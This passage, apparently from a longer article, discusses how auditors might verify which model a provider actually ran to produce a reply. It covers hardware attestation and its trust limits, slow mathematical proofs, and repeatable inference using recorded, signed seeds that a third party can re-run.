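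The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and the measurement covers only what runs inside the sealed area, so a classifier or router outside it could still change undetected. The overhead could be higher for leading models, which run on many chips at once. A purely mathematical proof that a given model produced a reply would remove the need to trust the hardware, but Chauvin and colleagues report that such proofs take several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters.

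A provider could offer repeatable inference on request, using batch-independent arithmetic only for replies that may need checking and keeping its faster software for ordinary traffic. An auditor could ask for a repeatable reply, and the provider would record the seed. If someone later disputed the reply, a trusted third party could run the same prompt with the same seed on the same snapshot and compare the tokens. A signed record of the seed would prevent the provider from substituting another one afterwards, but nobody could run the check if the provider had deleted the snapshot.
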